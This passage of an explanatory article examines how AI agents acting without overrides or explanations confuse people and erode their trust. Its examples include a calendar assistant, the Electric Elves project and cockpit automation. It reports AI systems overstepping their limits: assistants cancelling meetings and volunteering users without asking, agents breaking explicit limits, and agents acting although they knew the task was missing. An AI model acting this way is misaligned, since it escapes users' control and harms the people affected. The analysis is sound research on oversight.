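# How AI systems that act without overrides or explanations cause confusion and distrust in human-AI teams

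## What do autonomy, override and explanation mean in a human-AI team?

Human-AI teaming is the study and practice of people working alongside AI systems that have their own tasks. Many of these systems give advice and also take actions, such as moving appointments, editing files or steering vehicles. Sometimes the people around them cannot stop or reverse an action, or cannot find out why the system took it. Researchers first looked among pilots and plant operators for the confusion and distrust this can cause. The same questions now arise with office assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

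Suppose six people have a project meeting on Tuesday at ten, and an AI assistant with access to their calendars moves it to Thursday at four. The assistant asked nobody first and gave no reason in the calendar entry, and the calendar has no button to move the meeting back.

Some definitions of a human-AI team are stricter than others. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* requires only that at least one person and one autonomous agent pursue an objective, each with a distinct role. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves the term for the most interdependent collaboration, which must also involve social bonding, and *Human–Autonomy Teaming* lists agency, communication and interdependence among the essentials. The calendar assistant meets the loose definition, since it handles scheduling for a project that the six people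 share. It would fail the stricter ones because nobody has a social bond with it and it moved the meeting without telling anyone. The loose definition is more useful here because a definition that excludes machines that don't communicate would leave out the cases most likely to cause trouble.

The assistant's silence matters because the assistant acts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. If the assistant had read six calendars, spotted a clash and only proposed Thursday at four, the organiser would still have had to move the meeting herself, and she could have stopped a bad change by ignoring the proposal. When the assistant also moves the meeting, a bad choice has already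 taken effect by the time she sees it. It also affects her five colleagues, who may never have used the assistant.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 publicly documented failures between people and AI systems. They point out that earlier research assumed the user was present for every output, because it was still the user who acted on the world. AI agents are systems that carry out several steps towards a user's goal by using software, accounts or devices, and they can act in the user's place.

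### Autonomy as a scale

Autonomy is how much an AI system decides and does between points of human involvement. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes an early ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for undersea teleoperation, the remote control of underwater equipment. Parasuraman and colleagues refined the idea by letting the level vary by function. The calendar assistant could gather and analyse information unsupervised but wait for a person before changing anything, a difference that matters to the team and that a single autonomy level would hide.

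Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe the scale from the user's side. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they name five roles that a user can hold. Applied to the meeting, the roles look like this:

| User's role | What happens to the meeting | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
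| Operator | The user looks for a new time; the assistant lists free slots on request | Everything; the assistant changes nothing without a command or approval |
| Collaborator | User and assistant draft a plan together and divide the work | Edit the plan, or take over the assistant's part at any moment |
| Consultant | The assistant plans the move and asks which times the user prefers | Pause the work and request changes, perhaps with no direct control |
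| Approver | The assistant picks Thursday at four and waits for a yes | Accept or reject the actions that need sign-off |
| Observer | The assistant moves the meeting and records the move in a log | Read the log, or shut the assistant down |

The user in the example seems to be an observer, but could equally be an approver whose assistant seeks permission only for consequential actions, if nobody listed calendar changes among them. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. They also use "user" to mean whoever made the request, so colleagues who only receive the new time have none of the five roles.

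Researchers disagree about how freely developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set it separately from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, also covers one by Morris and colleagues (2023) that ties higher autonomy to progress in capability. The test that Feng and colleagues propose leaves some room for that view, because it assigns a level by the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a set success rate, and a more capable agent will often need less. Their main point still holds for the calendar, because the same assistant could have sent a question and waited for the answer.

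Autonomy is poorly calibrated when it does not fit the system's reliability, how serious and reversible its errors are, or what its users agreed to. The assistant may have failed only in the last respect, because nobody had given it the job of deciding, even if Thursday at four suits everyone.

### Kinds of override

An override is any way for a person to limit, stop, correct or reverse what the system does. It helps only if it is also an affordance, an action that the interface offers and the user can notice and use. An undo command four menus deep is of little use to most of the team because they are unlikely to notice it.

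The earliest kind of control is setting limits beforehand. For example, the organiser tells the assistant never to move a meeting of more than three people. The organiser doesn't have to pay attention later, but must foresee which limits will be needed, and a limit works only if the software follows it. Wang and colleagues found agents that broke explicit limits, and classed these cases as insufficient control.

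Stopping an agent means halting an action already under way. A calendar change takes a fraction of a second, so a person can't stop it unless the designers build in a delay. While sorting their incidents, Wang and colleagues had to separate two failures that look alike from outside. In one, the person sees the error but has no chance to intervene, and in the other she intervenes but the agent carries on anyway. A delay would fix only the first.

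Redirecting means changing the course of the work without stopping it, such as keeping a meeting this week but moving it to the morning. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, collaborators can make such a change directly, whereas consultants may have to send the agent a message and hope that it interprets the message correctly.

Undoing a change restores the earlier record but does not reverse what people did because of the change. Software can move a calendar entry back to Tuesday at ten, but a colleague who has since promised Tuesday morning to a client is still committed. An undo button therefore becomes less useful the later the organiser notices the change.

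The observer's only remaining control is to switch the capability off, which also removes everything useful it did. Wang and colleagues describe how the design-software company Figma disabled its Make Design tool after it kept reproducing Apple's weather app from generic requests. No narrower constraint was available.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard, recommends that automation allow manual override. It also recommends that automation never veto a user's action without leaving a way around the veto, unless the user has too little time to decide. That exception is unlikely to apply to a meeting a day away, when the user still has time to decide.

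### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is an account, given to the user, of what the system did or will do and why. For the moved meeting, it could include four things: what the system is doing ("Moving the project meeting from Tuesday at ten to Thursday at four"), the reason (two people had a clash), the next step (such as booking a room and sending new invitations), and how sure the system is (fairly sure that Thursday works, but one calendar is private).

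None of these can replace the others. If the system tells the organiser only the new time, she doesn't know why it changed, and if it gives only the reason, she doesn't know that invitations are about to go out. Only an account of the next step reaches her before the system acts, so only that can help her prevent the action. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* describes a different use for statements of confidence, which help people know when to scrutinise the system and when to defer to it.

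The FAA standard recommends that automation keep users informed of its mode, intent, function and output, and give feedback on the purpose of each action. It calls automation with poor feedback "silent". Silent automation can surprise its users, a problem known as automation surprise.

Override and explanation are separate remedies. If the organiser has an undo button but no explanation, she can move the meeting back to Tuesday but cannot tell whether she should, since the assistant may have moved it because the client cancelled. An explanation without an undo button would tell her why the meeting moved but leave her unable to move it back.

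### Trust, distrust and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system in a situation where it could fail. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of earlier research, defines trust as the attitude that precedes this willingness, namely that an agent will help achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Under both definitions, trust differs from reliance, which is behaviour. An organiser may trust an AI assistant but leave it off because setting it up takes too long, or distrust it but keep using it because her employer requires it.

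Distrust is the expectation that a system will fail or act against one's wishes. Lee and See use the word more narrowly, for trust that falls short of what the system can do, which makes distrust a mistake by definition. In the wider sense, distrust can be correct. Suppose the organiser needs one minute to check a rescheduled meeting, and the team loses thirty minutes to each bad move that nobody catches. If four moves in ten are bad, the average loss from an unchecked move is twelve minutes, so she is right to expect trouble and check every one. If one move in a hundred is bad, the average loss is eighteen seconds, and checking every move wastes her time. This assumes that she can fix the bad moves she finds. Without an override, checking mostly just lets her find out about them sooner.

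Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. An assistant might handle two-person meetings well and meetings across time zones badly, and an organiser with one overall level of trust would be wrong about both. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the ability to tell such functions apart. They also describe a temporal version, in which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability.

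Poor calibration goes with two kinds of poor reliance. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as overreliance on automation, including leaving it alone when it is wrong, and disuse as neglect or underuse of it. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Letting an assistant edit six calendars with no notice and no undo arguably counts as abuse. The term is useful for placing the fault with the people who set the system up when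 the visible symptom is a user who refuses to touch it.

The goal is therefore appropriate trust rather than more trust. Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and the FAA standard warns that users with high trust may overlook errors. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that a direct assessment of calibration has to compare users' trust with independent evidence of the system's performance. If the team reports more trust in the assistant in a survey after a redesign, that could be progress or a new hazard, and the trust ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

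### The causal claim, link by link

The claim that AI systems cause confusion and distrust when they act without overrides or explanations combines several smaller claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. Confusion, distrust and harm can also occur separately. For example, the organiser may be confused by a change that turns out well, or may fully understand a bad one and still miss the meeting.

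*A lack of explanation leads to confusion.* A person's mental model of a system is her picture of what it does, when and why. She is confused when events no longer fit that picture. An experimenter could show two groups the same meetings rescheduled by an AI assistant, give only one group the reasons, and ask both to predict the assistant's next move. If the reasons did not improve the predictions, the link between missing explanations and confusion would be in doubt.

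*Users who can't override an AI system are exposed to its errors.* This is almost true by definition, but the amount of harm depends on how often the system errs. A fair test would hold the error rate fixed, vary only whether users have an override, and record whether they notice errors in time to use it.

*Confusion and exposure each lower trust.* These two claims need separate evidence. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and that people relied on faulty automation if they knew of the fault in advance. They also cite work in which people lost trust in automation that performed well but did not behave as they expected. These findings fit the claim about confusion, but they concern predictability in general, and an explanation is only one way to make a system predictable. The evidence on exposure is more indirect.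 *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* reports that people rely less on AI when the stakes are high, because of the risk they perceive. Being unable to undo an action raises its stakes, but the finding is about reliance and does not isolate the effect of an override on trust.

*Low trust leads to disuse or constant checking.* The response also depends on a person's confidence in her own ability. In research that Lee and See review, operators with low trust in the system and high confidence in themselves tended towards manual control. Similarly, errors in a vehicle navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. An organiser who knows her colleagues' habits well will probably give up on the assistant sooner than a newcomer will. If her employer does not let her turn it off, she can only check every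 change.

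## When should an AI act, ask or wait?

The calendar assistant could have moved the meeting, sent the organiser a question or left the calendar alone. Calling its autonomy poorly calibrated implies there is a way to work out which it should have done. Horvitz proposed one in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), using another calendar assistant as his example. LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype, ran on top of the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want an appointment. It then opened a filled-in appointment for her to check, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing.

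Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their likelihood. He considers four outcomes, since the system may act or hold back and the user may or may not want the action. Once each outcome has a value, acting is better than holding back only if the chance that she wants the action exceeds a threshold, which Horvitz writes as p*. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action and slightly worse than taking a wanted one without asking. The system should therefore do nothing when the chance is low, ask when it is moderate and act when it is high.

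### A worked example

A simplified version of the rule uses four quantities. Let p be the chance that the user wants the action, B the gain if she does, C the loss if she doesn't, and k the burden on her of answering a question. Waiting counts as 0, so B and C measure how much better or worse acting is than doing nothing. Acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C. Asking is worth pB − k, because she has to answer the question either way but the action goes ahead only if she says yes.

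Suppose, for illustration, that B = 1, C = 9 and k = 0.1, so an unwanted move does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good. An undo button might cut C to 1.

| | No undo (C = 9) | Undo (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking beats waiting above | p = 0.1 | p = 0.1 |
| Acting beats waiting above | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
| Acting beats asking above | p ≈ 0.989 | p = 0.9 |

Without an undo button, an assistant that is 95% sure should still ask. With one, it should go ahead.

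Acting is better than asking when the probability that the user wants the action is above 1 − k/C, where k is the burden of asking and C is the harm from an unwanted action. The action's benefit, B, doesn't affect this threshold because a user who wants the action gets the benefit either way. A developer therefore can't justify skipping the question by pointing out how useful the action is. Urgency can still matter, because a question that causes a delay has a higher k.

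Horvitz expected the thresholds to change with the user's circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should need more confidence before it acts. When she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the system should need less. He also recommended doing less under uncertainty. For example, if LookOut could not identify the day of an appointment, it showed the user the relevant week and let her choose. A smaller action also reduces the harm of a wrong guess, even if the user doesn't notice an undo button.

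### Three things called calibration

Suppose the assistant estimates p at 0.99, but users actually want only 80% of such moves. With C = 9, the assistant calculates an expected value of 0.90 for acting and 0.89 for asking, so it acts. Acting actually averages −1.0, while asking would have averaged 0.7. With the undo button, acting averages 0.6, only 0.1 less than asking. An undo button therefore limits the damage from overconfidence, provided that users notice the bad moves in time.

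The system's confidence was poorly calibrated in this example. It would be well calibrated if users wanted about 99% of the actions that the system rated as 99% likely to be wanted.

An assistant's autonomy is well calibrated if it acts, asks or waits when the true values of p, B, C and k make that the best choice. Accurate confidence is not enough. An assistant that correctly puts p at 0.8 also scores −1.0 per move if its developers told it to act whenever p exceeds 0.5. Underconfidence usually does less harm. If the assistant puts p at 0.9 when it is really 0.995, it asks a needless question and loses about 0.06.

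The user's trust can be well calibrated even when the assistant's confidence and level of autonomy are both wrong. For example, the organiser may correctly expect one in five of the assistant's moves to be unwanted. Showing her the assistant's confidence can help only if the figure is accurate.

AI agents' estimates of their own chances of success are often inaccurate. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for these estimates before, during and after a task, and found overconfidence at every stage. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work produced the best-calibrated estimates. Training may also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that rewarding an agent for matching its stated confidence to the outcome made that confidence a usable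 early warning of failure. However, the agent mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, rather than which attempts at a given task would fail, and the evidence comes mostly from a small model in two text-based environments.

These studies measure whether the agent will succeed, while p in the formula is the chance that the user wants the action. Asking the user mostly clarifies what she wants. If the organiser agrees to a new time and the assistant then books it in the wrong time zone, her answer has not prevented the mistake. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has agents score their doubt about the request separately from their doubt about succeeding. On its scale for the request, 0 means that the goal settles everything, and 0.5 means that the agent would be guessing at a preference the user probably has but did not state.

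For doubts about competence, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a different rule, under which an agent should hand the decision to a person when its expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Even a very uncertain agent should therefore keep the decision if the person would do no better. Handing over is most useful before the agent has committed to anything, since side effects can accumulate afterwards.

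### Electric Elves: what happens when nobody answers

The formula assumes that the user replies. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a system that had to work even when users didn't reply. Electric Elves was a team of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where ten members of a research group used it heavily between June and December 2000. Each had an assistant called Friday, which tracked its user's location, ordered her lunch, put her forward for research presentations and rescheduled meetings if she was running late.

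The hardest of these decisions was whether the user would reach a meeting on time. She usually knew better than Friday did, but constant questions would have disrupted her work, and a late answer could leave everyone else waiting in the meeting room.

The first version of Friday learned its rules from examples. It recorded about a dozen attributes of each decision, asked the user what she preferred, and asked whether she wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. A standard algorithm turned her answers into two decision trees, which are branching sets of rules. One tree determined the action and the other determined whether to ask first. Early tests were promising, but when Friday needed to ask, it waited indefinitely for the reply while colleagues wasted their time. The developers then made Friday act alone if five minutes passed without an answer.

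The group ran this version around the clock, and it failed badly in several ways:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had over-generalised from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
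- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

The time limit was a mistake because Friday learned nothing new about what the user wanted from five minutes of silence. With the illustrative numbers again (p = 0.8, C = 9) and a user who answers half the questions in time, an assistant that asks and does nothing if she is silent earns 0.3 on average, while one that asks and then acts anyway earns −0.2.

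LookOut also stopped waiting after a while, but it then withdrew its offer. That was a safe default because the user could still make the appointment herself and nobody else was waiting. Scerri and colleagues criticise Horvitz's approach for not considering late or missing answers. Their criticism is strongest for teams, where doing nothing also causes problems.

Their replacement planned several moves ahead. It chose among what they call transfer-of-control strategies, sequences of steps that pass a decision between the agent and a person or change the deadline. For example, Friday could ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to give her more time, ask again, and finally decide for itself. Postponing inconveniences the other attendees, but it may do less harm than making a bad decision or leaving them waiting with no news.

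To compare these sequences, the researchers estimated how good Friday's decision would be relative to the user's, how soon the user was likely to reply, how fast the harm from waiting would grow, and how much disruption a postponement would cause. Users took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box at their workstations, but about an hour on a handheld device. The researchers used these estimates in a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and how likely and desirable each outcome is. An algorithm then calculated the best action in each of 2,800 situations for a given meeting. The model effectively ruled out a fourth postponement, so Friday could no longer postpone a meeting 50 times.

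The calculations show why one fixed rule had failed. For a small meeting with the user in her office, deciding alone had an expected utility of 14.8, compared with −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. Asking and then taking the decision back scored 41.9, and adding a postponement in between raised this only to 42.05. When she was away from the department, the same postponement lowered the score from 31.4 to 28.0, because she was less likely to answer there even with more time.

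Over seven months the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the Fridays usually made at least half of those delays without help. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the earlier disasters, and that its remaining mistakes were typically questions asked a few minutes too early. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the developers were among the users and did not run the old and new versions side by side. They also concede that subjective feedback makes it hard to tell whether a decision was the best one.

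Users still had reasons for unease after Friday's decisions improved. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided that they were late, and users felt they had less privacy because Friday posted their location on a web page. A later retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008), lists privacy, social norms and adjustable autonomy (the question of when an agent should hand over control) among the problems that the project had not anticipated. The project had set out to study coordination among software agents.

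### Estimating stakes and preferences

The rule depends on accurate numbers, and C is especially hard to estimate. In the calendar example, C should include the time of all six people, but the assistant has learned mostly from one of them. Scerri and colleagues tested how much such estimates matter by varying the weights in their model. Small changes made little difference near the values they had chosen, but at other values they sometimes altered Friday's behaviour dramatically. A developer working with a different office therefore could not safely copy the settings.

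They also found that as rescheduling became more disruptive, Friday asked more often at first and then less, so higher stakes did not always call for more questions. When rescheduling was only slightly disruptive, Friday could decide alone because mistakes did little harm. When it was very disruptive, Friday could confidently leave the meeting at its scheduled time.

Users could correct the model without estimating any utilities. Some barred Friday from moving meetings into the lunch hour, and others barred it from acting alone in certain situations. LookOut similarly let users set the thresholds for asking and acting. Hard limits are also a natural way to represent what users have agreed to, which the formula omits. In the formula, a large enough B can justify acting without permission when asking is impossible. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues that, for systems that choose between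 staying silent, asking, assisting and acting, a large benefit can't make up for a lack of authorisation.

Recent research tries to have language models estimate for themselves whether a question is worth asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object to the common practice of asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level, because the right level changes with the stakes. In their method, the model first assigns probabilities to the things the user might want. For each question it could ask, it predicts the likely answers and estimates how much better its final choice would be, on average, with the answer than without it. It asks the best question if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user, then repeats the process until no question is worth asking, and acts.

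In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One test mixed animal guessing, where a correct answer was worth 1 point, with diagnosis, where it was worth 10. The experimenters set these stakes, but no one tells a calendar assistant how much more a client meeting matters than a team lunch.

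*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a separate controller on simulated outcomes. For each option, the controller predicts the chance of success, how many interactions it will take and the risk of a critical error, then picks the option with the best overall score. But if each option is simulated only once, chance alone can put the options in the wrong order.

Some agents don't ask even when they don't know what the user wants. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) blanked out the task description and gave models the choice of acting or asking for the missing information. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, acted in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory and 94.6% in a simulated shop. Some of the situations contained cues about what to do next, so acting was sometimes reasonable. However, some responses acknowledged that the task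 was missing and then proceeded anyway, a problem that better estimates of C would not solve.

### What a question costs

Answering questions takes effort, so an agent should not ask about everything. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) measured this burden by giving every question a base number of points, plus more if it was hard to read or not worth asking. A question is not worth asking if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. To check the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with more burden points more tiring 75% of the time. Questions not worth asking explained most of this result, and question length explained little of it.

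The researchers then limited eight language models to one, two or three questions per task in simulated customer service. The limits reduced the burden on the user by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively. The agents kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions, but agents that asked nothing already earned much of that reward. Of the reward that questions added, the agents kept 49%, 71% and 80%. A limit of one question therefore loses about half the benefit of asking, which may be worthwhile for a busy user but not when errors are serious.

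Instructions to ask sparingly reduced the burden of asking by only 16%, and a rule adapted from Dong and colleagues did not reduce it. This conflicts with the earlier success of their method, but the two tests differed. The adapted rule applied a threshold to how much a question would reveal about the user's needs, while the original method weighed the question's effect on the final choice. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by a further 13%, with little loss of reward.

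The models also differed greatly in how useful their questions were. In telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while the much newer GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. But asking fewer questions is not always better. In the shopping test, even agents with no limit on questions learned only 31% of the requirements that the simulated customer was holding back. The results may differ with real customers, because Zhang and colleagues used only simulated users, and in a smaller test the value of reviewing questions depended on how readily those users volunteered information.

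When an agent should ask also depends on what else needs the person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available. Each agent can search existing records for a missing detail, ask the person, or do work that doesn't need the answer. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, even if it could still search, because the person can reply while it works. If it finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question.

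In this model, no method that ranks the waiting questions by looking at each agent separately is always optimal, because each question also delays the other agents' questions. In simulations, a policy that accounted for these delays had total costs 18–31% lower on average than three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the system already knows how likely a search is to succeed, so the reduction could be smaller in a real office.

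### When one bad action ends the relationship

The expected-utility rule treats each decision as if the user will keep using the assistant whatever happens. But a user can stop after one bad experience, and the developers then lose the chance to show that the assistant's other actions were good. C should include the loss from abandonment. Suppose, again for illustration, that an undo button has reduced C to 1, but each unwanted move has a one-in-ten chance of making the organiser abandon an assistant that would have been worth another 70 units to her. The expected loss from abandonment is 7, which raises C to 8, so the assistant should ask unless p exceeds 0.9875, almost the same threshold as without an undo button.

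This would favour starting an assistant with little autonomy and giving it more as its record improves. But too many questions can also make people stop using the assistant, or lead them to approve requests without reading them. The experiments by Dong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues score each task separately, so they can't show how either kind of mistake affects whether people keep using an agent.

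## Why do unexplained actions confuse people?

An AI assistant can make a good decision and still confuse the people it affects. Suppose a client emails on Sunday night that she can't make Tuesday's project meeting, and the calendar assistant, which can read the project's inbox, moves the meeting to Thursday. The organiser hasn't seen the email, and she thinks the assistant moves meetings only when calendars clash. None do, so she expects the meeting to stay on Tuesday and is confused on Monday to find that it has moved.

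Her prediction failed because the assistant acted on information that she couldn't see. As far as she can tell, it either misread a calendar or had a good reason that is hidden from her. Both would leave the same entry in her calendar, so the entry gives her no evidence for either explanation over the other.

She therefore can't tell whether to undo the move or how to correct her mental model of the assistant. To predict the next move, she would need to know that emails in the inbox can prompt one, but she has no sign of this. She might decide that the assistant prefers afternoons, which would make her model less accurate. Or she might leave her model unchanged and be surprised again when a similar email prompts another move. With an accurate note reading "Client can't make Tuesday", she would have known what to do now and what to expect in future.

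### Mode errors in the cockpit

A system can also surprise people when they lose track of its mode, a setting that changes what the same control does. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to turn on the DVD player but turns off the television because the remote is in TV mode. This is a mode error, an action that would have been right in a different mode.

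Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied such errors in the Flight Management System, which steers an airliner along a route that the pilots enter. The system offered at least five ways to change altitude. It could also change modes without a command, because the aircraft had reached a target or because the pilots' settings would have made the flight unsafe. The pilots therefore had to remember what they had told the system and work out what it had done since.

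Sarter and Woods's account of the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore shows how hard it could be to notice a mode change. When the pilot selected a lower altitude, the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, so the selection also switched on a mode in which the engines idled and the automation ignored the altitude limits entered earlier. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't realise how close he was to the old target, and so had no reason to expect a new mode or look for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover. Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness, lists the 1992 crash of another A320 at Strasbourg as a possible mode-awareness error.

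Sarter and Woods asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe times when the system had surprised them. Many of the 135 who replied described vertical navigation, the function that manages climbs and descents. Thirty-eight reports concerned how it calculated a path, and another 28 concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew had not changed the planned figure in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a memorable experience were probably more likely to, so the survey is better evidence of what surprises pilots than of how often they are surprised.

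The researchers then watched ten crews train for the 737-300 and used what they had learned to design an experiment. Twenty pilots each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown highly automated airliners for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played both co-pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced faults and recorded what the pilots did. During quiet stretches, the pilots also had to predict what the system would do next.

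Few had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. Unusual events were much harder:

- Sixteen of the 20 described a way of abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots that left the automatic throttle connected. At that speed it would have pushed the throttles forward again after the pilot pulled them back.
- Only three could name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode, and seven could name none. A pilot might have to leave it at once to avoid another aircraft.
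- Some took several minutes to notice that they had lost the radio signal guiding them down to the runway. They were looking straight at the display, but the sign of the fault there was that some markers had disappeared.

In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods trace such problems to gaps in pilots' mental models and displays that make it hard to see what the automation is doing. Each makes the other worse, because a pilot with a faulty model doesn't know which part of the display to watch, and a pilot who gets little feedback can't discover that her model is faulty. They quote a colleague, Earl Wiener, on the three questions pilots most often ask in automated cockpits: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? These are almost the same as the first three parts of an explanation of the moved meeting. However, the experiment did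 not compare the usual displays with better ones, so it can't show how many of the mistakes better feedback would have prevented.

### Silent automation and people who only watch

Norman (1989) argues in *The "Problem" of Automation* that people wrongly blame automation for accidents caused by poor feedback. In one of his cases, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

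Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automatic in both cases because someone or something else is doing it. But a first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the captain would have started looking for the reason. The autopilot made the same corrections silently. Norman argues that people can update their mental model of an automated system only through the feedback it gives them, and this crew noticed almost none.

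Another of Norman's cases, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod, involved no automation. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack, and didn't answer the first officer's warnings. He rarely answered anyway, so his silence did not alarm the first officer. Norman uses the crash to show that silence can be dangerous whether a person or a machine is flying. The crash also weakens his comparison, because it shows that human colleagues don't always keep each other informed.

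Norman conceded that information was available even in the 747, since the autopilot worked by turning the same control wheel the pilots used, but nobody noticed. Feedback therefore has to attract attention at the right time, and he thought designers did not yet know how to achieve this. More alarms would not help, because crews already had too many unreliable ones. His evidence is a few accidents and a thought experiment, which make a plausible case but don't measure the effect of better feedback.

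*Ironies of Automation*, an earlier paper on industrial plants, helps to explain why people miss such signs. Bainbridge (1983) points out that automation often leaves a person to watch a system that rarely fails. Experiments on attention had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The watcher gradually loses situation awareness, her grasp of what is happening now and where it is leading. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no time to do this, and her skills may also have faded from lack of use.

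Even an attentive person may be unable to check a computer's decisions. Bainbridge argues that if a company installed the computer because it can take more into account than people can, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them, only judge whether they seem acceptable. Someone who disagrees with a decision can't trace the reasoning back to the point where they would have chosen differently, unless the computer uses methods and works at a speed that they can follow. Bainbridge also concludes that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

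In a later essay on self-driving cars, Norman made the related point that automation is most dangerous when it does nearly all of the job, because its supervisors learn to expect that nothing will go wrong. The calendar organiser faces a milder version of this problem. The half-hour limit has little bearing on her, since she isn't staring at a screen for hours. But after a hundred good moves she has probably stopped checking the assistant's work, and when she does notice a strange move, she has little recent experience to judge it by.

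### First-time users of AI agents

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, looked for similar confusion among users of two commercial AI agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Both could control a web browser and carry out long tasks from a typed request. The 31 participants used chatbots often but had never used an agent. In hour-long video sessions, each attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They said aloud what they thought was happening and what they expected next, then answered questions and rated how easy the agent was to use.

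The ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, were mostly high:

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Budgeting | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Making slides | 69.8 | 90.6 |

The differences were statistically significant for holidays and slides but not for budgeting. However, only 9 to 13 people gave each rating, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the figures are weak evidence about which agent is better. They do show that many participants were impressed. One had expected to supply the source material for her slides and was delighted when the agent did all the research. The researchers had picked tasks the agents could do, and they suggest novelty may have raised the ratings.

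Shome and colleagues nevertheless found five barriers to using the agents well:

- The agents' behaviour did not match users' mental models. People did not know how much detail to give or what part they should play once work began.
- The agents presumed trust before earning it, for example by needing a user to sign in to her accounts.
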